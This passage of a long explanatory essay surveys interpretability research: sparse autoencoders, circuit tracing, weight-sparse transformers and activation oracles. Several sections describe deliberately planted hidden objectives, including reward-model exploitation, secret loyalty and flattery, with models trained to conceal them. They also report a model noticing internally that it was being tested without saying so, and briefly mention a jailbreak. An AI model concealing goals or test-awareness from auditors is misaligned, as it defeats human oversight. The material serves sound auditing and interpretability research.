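*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation.

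Suppose that x = (3, 4), λ is 1, c is zero, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The third feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.5, so its strength is 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the other two are off, the rebuilt activation is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. The alternatives are worse, even with the best possible strengths:

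| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| First at 2.5, second at 3.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Third at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

One active feature gives a lower loss than two, as the penalty is designed to ensure. But the language model might store two separate properties here, "in French" along the first axis and "about cooking" along the second. If so, the middle row describes the model correctly, but the last row, with a compound "French cooking" feature, still has the lower loss.

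### Failures an engineer has seen before

If a feature's ReLU outputs zero on every input, the loss above gives it no gradient, so training can't revive it. These "dead" features are a problem familiar from training other networks with ReLUs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and periodically reset the dead features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Anthropic's 2025 recipe tries to prevent dead features by setting the starting biases so that roughly 10,000 features are active on each input, and by adding a small penalty that gives inactive features a gradient.

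A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling a dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B from about 16,000 features to 49,000 raised the share of dead features from 77.4 to 89.4 per cent. The number of live features rose only from about 3,700 to 5,200. Using cosine similarity instead of a dot product to score matches in the encoder cut the dead share to 28.2 per cent at the original size.

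Sometimes features die because of the activations an autoencoder is trained on. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when one autoencoder design was trained on many models with the same range of learning rates, the share of dead features ranged from under 5 per cent to over 95. Every language model in the study had at least one setting with no dead features, while for many vision and protein models, more than half the features died in every setting. The models with the most dead features had a few activation dimensions that were large on every input. Badly scaled inputs like these are among the first things a training engineer would check.

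The rest of Anthropic's recipe would look familiar too. It uses the Adam optimiser, batches of 32,768 activations, and a learning rate of 0.0002 that falls to zero over the last fifth of the run. It also caps the size of each gradient, a standard defence against unstable steps. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and grows throughout training.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model, tested whether a method that had worked on a one-layer transformer would work at that scale. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had found no satisfactory equivalent of test loss, so they used several signals together, including whether the features made sense on inspection. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues decided that the training loss was a good enough proxy, which let them "treat dictionary learning as a standard machine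 learning problem".

The researchers then fit scaling laws, as a pretraining team does. The compute a run needs grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so they trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two and found the lowest loss for each compute budget. As the budget grew, the best number of features and the best number of steps both followed approximate power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell along another power law. They extrapolated these trends to choose settings for the largest run, much as DeepSeek had done for language models.

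The three final autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variance. Features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens were counted as dead, though some may just have been rare. They made up 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the three dictionaries respectively, so the largest had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

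Many features were abstract. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. The study showed that the method could produce interpretable features in a production model, but it left open whether the loss was the right thing to minimise.

### The setting that the loss can't choose

In the small example, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the third feature's best strength to 4.95 and cuts the loss from 4.75 to 0.50, but the dictionary and the feature's meaning stay the same. Losses at different values of λ therefore can't be compared. In pretraining, an engineer can choose a weight decay by trying several values and comparing the loss on held-out text, without the decay term. Leaving out the sparsity penalty in the same way would favour λ = 0, which gives up on sparsity.

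Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 because dictionaries with low losses at that value tended to have interpretable features. They had little confidence that this was the best choice or that no other objective would work better. The partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested show that good scores can be poor evidence of learned features.

### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at one place in a model, but not how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to get at those connections. It predicts what each MLP will add to the residual stream from what the stream contained beforehand. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For the third MLP:

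predicted output = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

Here a₁ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the matrix that turns them into a contribution at layer 3. The loss is the squared prediction error, summed over all the MLPs, plus a tanh sparsity penalty. The team again chose the penalty's weight by judgement, aiming for a few hundred active features per token because graphs built that way looked interpretable.

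The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. To guide outside researchers, the team estimated that a transcoder with 5 million features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 per cent of the GPU-hours in SmolLM3's main run. The features are split across many chips. Each chip computes part of every prediction, and the chips then sum these parts over the network. This closely resembles the tensor parallelism that caused SmolLM3's worst fault. Training a cross-layer transcoder also multiplies network traffic per chip by the number of layers in the model, compared with training a separate transcoder for each layer, and someone has to notice and fix that bottleneck.

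Researchers can then replace the MLPs with the trained features. To study one prompt, they hold the attention weights at their values from the original model and add a correction, called an error node, wherever the features miss part of an MLP's output. Each feature then contributes its strength times the link's weight to the next feature's input, so a feature with strength 2 and a link of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer.

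The team gave a small 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". The full graphs can have millions of links, so a program prunes them, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes and losing 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

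### How much the graphs leave out

Without the error nodes, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original model's next token on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The team had left out easy prompts, where the model was right with more than 80 per cent confidence. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

The output matches exactly only because the researchers add error nodes to supply whatever was missing. In one graph that the team offers as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39 per cent came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The problem is worst with unusual prompts. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters, but the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled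 words was an error node.

Larger dictionaries reduce these errors, though with diminishing returns. They can't fix the treatment of attention, because the method takes the attention weights as given. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The method also fails to explain induction, which researchers could already explain by reading query-key products from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a kind of regression.

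A good prediction can also come from the wrong mechanism. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if the chain is real. When the team altered features in both the original model and its replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in the layers after that. The team therefore uses the graphs to generate hypotheses, which it tests on the original model.

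### Terabytes of activations

All this training needs activations as data, and they take up far more room than text:

storage = tokens × dimensions × bytes per number × number of places saved

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token at one layer take 8,192 bytes. Activations for a billion tokens therefore take 8.2 terabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for the text itself. Training a cross-layer transcoder requires the input and output of the MLP at all 32 layers, which raises the total 64-fold to 524 terabytes.

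The activations also need shuffling. If documents average 2,000 tokens, a batch of 32,768 activations read in order comes from about 16 documents. A batch drawn at random from a billion tokens would come from nearly 32,000 documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without a shuffle gave significantly worse results. SmolLM3's engineers ran into a milder form of this problem when their dataloader read long documents straight through. Shuffling text takes fairly few resources, but shuffling activations means moving terabytes of data that don't fit in memory.

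In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked whether an autoencoder could reuse a smaller store of activations. They borrowed a formula from research on training language models with repeated text and fitted it to 96 runs. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 features did almost as well when it cycled through 20 million stored activations 64 times as when every activation was new. For Llama's stream, that reduces storage from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes. A dictionary eight times larger needed eight times as many activations.

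A training engineer would take that saving, but an interpretability researcher might hesitate. Koriagin and colleagues judged the result mainly by explained variance, which rare features barely affect. If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, and tokens are independent, a sample of 20 million has about a one in seven chance of missing it, and repeating the sample won't add it. Rare features may be the ones a safety team wants. More varied data improved reconstruction, but at two of the three dictionary sizes tested it also increased feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one, so the general feature doesn't activate in those cases.

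With very large models, even collecting the activations is difficult. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes its own work in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post that also advertises jobs. It wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. At 7,168 dimensions per token and two bytes per dimension, the activations take up 43 terabytes, or about 33 after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken 347 days.

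Goodfire therefore modified an inference server, a program designed to run large models quickly. Such servers merge tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, split long documents into pieces and spread each layer over several GPUs. Goodfire's engineers saved the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so each vector was complete. They copied the data out in the background to avoid stalling the model, then worked out which document and position each vector came from. Each machine of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished in about six hours.

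Building an activation pipeline depends on knowing how GPUs move data and hardly at all on knowing what a feature is. A mistake in matching activation vectors to tokens would spoil every later interpretation but might not raise the loss. Goodfire trained an autoencoder and reports using its features to steer the model's reasoning. Its throughput figures are more specific than its evidence about the features.

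### Use in late 2026

Researchers still train dictionaries, but the leading teams no longer aim mainly to decompose a model completely. Google DeepMind's team turned to more practical work first, partly because simple probes outperformed its autoencoders. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

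According to a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, sparse autoencoders are valuable for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers typically start from a worrying transcript, find the features active in it, and use those to check other transcripts or build attribution graphs.

Some newer tools need even more training skill. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but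 didn't mention this in its output. The training still rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations.

Other researchers doubt that a second network is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. His colleagues at Goodfire support this with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also note that few current tools are built on neurons. These results are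 only weeks old, but if they hold up, interpretability teams will have less need for people who can train dictionaries.

### Naming the features

The features in a trained dictionary come without labels, so researchers have to infer what each one represents. Bricken and colleagues checked one label, "Arabic script", in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of their text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent when the feature was strongly active and 25 per cent when it was barely active. The feature also missed the common prefix "al-", which a different feature covered. They could check this label because a program can recognise Arabic characters, but a label such as "fantasy games" would be much harder to check.

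Larger dictionaries can make labelling harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. They group related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

Researchers misinterpreted features even in addition, where they could test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had concluded from text examples alone that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse errors for something like refusal, which takes dozens of forms and has no set of correct answers to check against.

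An accurate label still doesn't show that a feature matters. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned readers against over-interpreting them. A model needs some representation of lies to follow a detective story, but having that representation is different from being able to lie, or from lying to a user.

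## Training models so that they can be interpreted

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a language model themselves. They can train it so that its computations are easier to read, or plant a secret in it so that they know the right explanation in advance. They can also train a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. Training is part of the interpretability method in all three cases, so skill at it should matter more than it does for analyzing a finished model.

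### Forcing most weights to zero

Circuits are hard to read partly because nearly every neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every part of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of those connections. They trained small transformers on Python code with a standard optimiser, and after each update they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

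To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program learned which parts of the model it could freeze at their average activation without raising the task error above a fixed level. The parts that remained were the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

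The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so at the end of the text it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value and copies it to the final position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

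The team put its explanation of a circuit for lists to a harder test. A Python list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The model detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then comparing the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list runs to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly write only one closing bracket. The team tried longer lists and found this mistake in both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted an error in models whose circuits the team hadn't studied.

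The team took about a day to explain each of the three circuits by hand, and it chose them because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial share of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### The price of readable circuits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for a sparse model as capable as SmolLM3, training it would take 8 to 82 years on the GPUs that trained SmolLM3 in a month. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

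They have two ideas for getting around this. One is to train a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and learn from them which circuits to look for in larger ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a first trial, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with the other mark. A second trial had a weaker effect, and the ordinary model in both had only four layers, so this work is still far from explaining a model that people use.

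### A model with a hidden goal

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait, so that they can test methods for finding it. The best-known example comes from Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later worked with a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training:

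1. The pretraining text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

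Several teams of researchers then competed to find the goal. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the contest was one of his favourite results in the field. Only some teams could use a sparse autoencoder, but most teams found the goal. The winning team had the autoencoder, and its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast, who formed a separate team, had started work.

With so few teams, the winners may simply have been better auditors. Nobody can settle this by replaying the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people who know the answer can't play again, and that there are too few expert auditors to fill many teams. When that project used AI agents as players, a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

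There is also some doubt about what the autoencoder contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one not trained on the invented documents. In their own version of the game, an autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help. The successful autoencoder may have worked largely by letting agents search for incriminating training data, which a pretraining engineer would recognise as another case of leaked test data.

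### Fifty-six more secrets

How researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to fine-tune it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

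The resulting models often confessed when asked, which would make the test too easy. The team therefore trained them again, either on rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour or with a method that also penalised the original confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one and two ways of training against confession, there are 56 models.

An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful addition was a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, which raised success to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the model was trained. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations.

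A researcher who had trained only the first kind of model would have overrated these tools. To build a fair test, a researcher therefore needs to know how different kinds of fine-tuning change a model, and to train the harder version as well. This takes little compute, because each behaviour is trained into a small set of extra weights in one pass over the data.

### Asking a model about activations

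Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original model's activations. The researcher runs the original model on a prompt, saves an activation v, and inserts it into the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token:

new stream = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the stream's existing content and ‖h‖ is its length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so the new stream is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size. The researcher then adds a plain-language question, such as "What is the assistant's goal?"

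The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions that the original model had received, such as what tone to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, adapted from seven existing datasets
- requests to guess up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which any text can supply without human labels

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. The team tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide information. In one test, the model gives clues to a word it has been trained never to say. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the model follows coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. But on one of the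 three tests, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the method much as a pretraining team would. They suspected that one part of the training data taught the oracle to be vague, because its questions often couldn't be answered from the activations. So they had another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that couldn't be answered from the text of the first. On a benchmark where guessing scores zero, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three random seeds. The score rose to 0.435 when they also trained on text the original model had written, read activations from better layers and inserted them more strongly.

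The team also found a fault in how people had been scoring oracles. On a test for flattery, an oracle got half the answers right, no better than chance, because it usually said "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a relatively higher score when "Yes" was correct. When a case whose answer was "Yes" was paired with one whose answer was "No", the oracle ranked them in the right order 83 per cent of the time. Anyone who has tuned a classifier would know to check the ranking as well as the accuracy.

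Another problem, specific to interpretability, is that an oracle can use an activation to reconstruct the text around it, then answer from that text. The answer may be right, but a person could have learned the same thing by reading the prompt. Bauer and colleagues designed their questions to make this shortcut harder.

### Plausible and false

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles are often wrong and rarely express uncertainty. Asking several times helps identify the more reliable answers. In Bauer's version of the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but they discarded four-fifths of the cases.

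Natural language autoencoders are harder to train. In these, one model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when both models started as plain copies of the language model, some runs produced garbled text even while the reconstruction improved, so they first fine-tuned both models on summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma 3 27B then took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

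The descriptions can help researchers trace a model's odd behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, sometimes before anything in the prompt indicated this. The researchers knew how fine-tuning data can go wrong, which let them guess that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They later found such examples.

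However, many details in the descriptions are invented. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis and two other names. The descriptions usually got the general subject right, and another language model using only the descriptions correctly answered about 80 to 85 per cent of simple questions about the text. This check can't establish whether claims about the model's internal processing are true, but the invented names are a reason to place little trust in claims that nobody can check.

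In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. That can happen because the reward is for reconstruction, not truth. Even true information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description is "horizontal". That rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no reward. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions that helped a model recover the activation from a noisy copy, where knowing "horizontal" does help. The rate of unsupported claims then rose more slowly.

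Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and had a separate model answer questions from the reconstructed text, which a person could also inspect. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. But it relies on the reconstruction that Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent, so it is better suited to showing what a model has read than what it is about to do.

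The most discouraging result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor had to judge in advance whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than when it only read the conversation.

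The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but when the detail did cause the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent of the descriptions included that causal link. Several members of the team had helped to invent these tools, so they had good reason to look for a benefit. They didn't let the predictor change the model's activations, so the result isn't evidence against patching. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used interventions and found that activations can provide information beyond the model's written reasoning. It also found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

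### Complete understanding or useful results

How much this matters depends on what interpretability is for. Nanda entered the field hoping researchers could understand everything important inside a network. He told 80,000 Hours that he had moved "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He no longer expects anyone to understand a model so well that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception, and he doubts that any other method can guarantee a model isn't deceptive. According to his MATS profile, he changed his view in mid-2024 and now does less basic science.

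His team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. By this standard, an expensive model with a readable circuit for quotation marks is hard to justify. Model organisms are easier to justify, because they provide a task with a known answer.

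Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious programme was far from dead. He cited increasingly simple and well-tested circuits, including his own team's, and argued that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is actually doing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking for a practical plan, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

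The appeal to Newton is a reason to fund some basic research, but it doesn't help anyone choose which, since anyone could make the same appeal for a hopeless programme. Gao's argument is stronger because the bracket circuit exposed an unknown fault in ordinary models. But he admits in his own paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. One of his suggestions in that case is to build a bridged sparse model for a single important subject, such as deception, which is close to the kind of project Nanda's team would choose.

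### The training skills each side uses

| Work | Training skills it uses | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Changing the optimiser's update, keeping runs stable, comparing models of several sizes, writing fast GPU code for sparse matrices | Tracing a circuit by hand and predicting where it will fail |
| Model organisms | Generating fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning, training against confessions | Making sure that the tools can't find the secret by a shortcut |
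| Models that describe activations | Designing datasets, choosing layers and learning rates, ablation runs, reinforcement learning | Telling information about the model from information about its text |

Gao's approach depends more on pretraining. Its next step, training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, would be a large project, and dead neurons already waste some of the compute. A pretraining engineer could start on that problem without knowing much about circuits.

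The pragmatic side mostly needs people who can fine-tune models, and the training jobs are often small enough to run on one machine. They can still go wrong in familiar ways, such as being sensitive to the learning rate. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on only one kind of data, it scored 91 per cent on one test with the best learning rate and 65 per cent with the second best. Nanda, who tells researchers to try simple methods first, was also the senior mentor on Bauer's study. Prompting requires no training and a probe requires very little, but testing whether they can uncover a hidden goal requires first training a model that has one.

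## Researchers who moved from training to interpretability

Several researchers have moved from training models to explaining them, and Emmanuel Ameisen has described his move in more detail than most. He began in applied machine learning, became head of AI at Insight Data Science, and wrote a book for product engineers. He told Latent Space in 2025 that the book, which has little to do with his current work, is for someone who wants to ship a simple fraud detector without making the usual mistakes. At Anthropic he fine-tuned production models and followed interpretability papers out of interest. He moved to interpretability once that interest was strong enough, and because better models made him keener to know how they worked. He then became lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 study that mapped how features in Claude lead to one another.

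### What Ameisen brought with him

The team's graphs led to experiments on how Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers found features for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so it was using the Texas features to work out the answer.

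In another case, a jailbreak got Claude to begin explaining how to make a bomb. The graph suggested that Claude could refuse only after it had finished a grammatical sentence. The team tested this by stopping Claude from finishing the sentence, and the jailbreak worked better, as predicted.

Ameisen thinks of research and engineering as one set of skills. Hardly anyone, he says, can hand an idea to an assistant and come back three months later for the result, so the person with the idea usually has to build the experiment too. Coding agents can do far more of that work now than when he said this. He qualified his claim about the value of quick execution, saying that execution is the hard part "certainly on fine tuning and to a certain extent on Interp". His evidence is informal, since it comes from watching colleagues change teams at Anthropic.

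He gave two other reasons why interpretability is easy to enter, and neither depends on a training background. Newcomers can study open models without a cluster, and the field is young enough that they have few concepts to learn first. If people from any background can get started quickly, Ameisen's success is weaker evidence that fine-tuning experience in particular helps.

Some of the work was of a new kind for Ameisen. In the O'Reilly podcast episode *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, he compares it to finding out how a mouse works, which he says is very different from analysing a program. His old job should help more with repairs. A programmer who finds a badly initialised variable can correct it, but someone who finds a fault inside a language model has to work out which training examples would correct it. Ameisen said the field couldn't yet do this reliably. The researchers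 who traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to half-translated training data came fairly close to doing it.

### From scaling laws to features

Tom Henighan worked on scaling laws and contributed to GPT-3 at OpenAI. As one of Anthropic's first employees, he helped build and manage the infrastructure for training and evaluating its models, and he later joined the interpretability team. He was a joint first author, with three others, on *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), which extended the toy models of superposition to limited training data and examined when a network memorises its examples. Someone who has studied scaling laws would naturally ask how results depend on the amount of data. Henighan lists all this on his homepage but doesn't comment on what carried over.

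Danny Hernandez followed a similar path. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helped show that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. He later studied scaling laws and used mechanistic interpretability to examine how repeated data affects a model as it learns. Repeated data is a practical problem for anyone short of training text, so this project also began with a question closely related to training.

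Jeff Wu worked on language models at OpenAI before he turned to interpretability. His entry in the LLMpeople directory, *Jeff Wu*, lists him as a co-author of papers on GPT-3, GPT-4 and training models to follow instructions. Leo Gao came from outside the large companies. In July 2020 he, Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded EleutherAI, an online group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group released a large text dataset called the Pile that year, and by early 2022 it had trained a model with 20 billion weights, which was for a time the largest open-source language model.

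Wu and Gao then used this experience directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Much as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, they compared designs in many small ablations and worked out how to scale the settings before launching the large run. They also proposed new ways to grade features, such as checking whether the autoencoder recovers features that researchers expect to find and whether each feature affects only a few things downstream. These grades generally improved as the autoencoders grew.

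Gao's next major project, the weight-sparse transformers, made less use of his training experience than its compute needs might suggest. Writing as leogao on the forum LessWrong in late 2025, he said his team had concentrated on getting the method to work and had hardly tried to make its code efficient. He therefore called the team's estimate of how much more compute these models need than ordinary ones "quite pessimistic". He thought later work could narrow the gap a lot, though probably not close it.

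Gao also doubts that fully understanding a GPT model would make training much cheaper. He thinks the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would achieve far more, because improving efficiency and explaining how a model generalises require understanding at different levels of abstraction. He was talking about knowledge, not skill, but this comment is the closest he comes to saying how his two kinds of work relate. Someone could be very good at making training efficient and still know little about what the finished model has learned.

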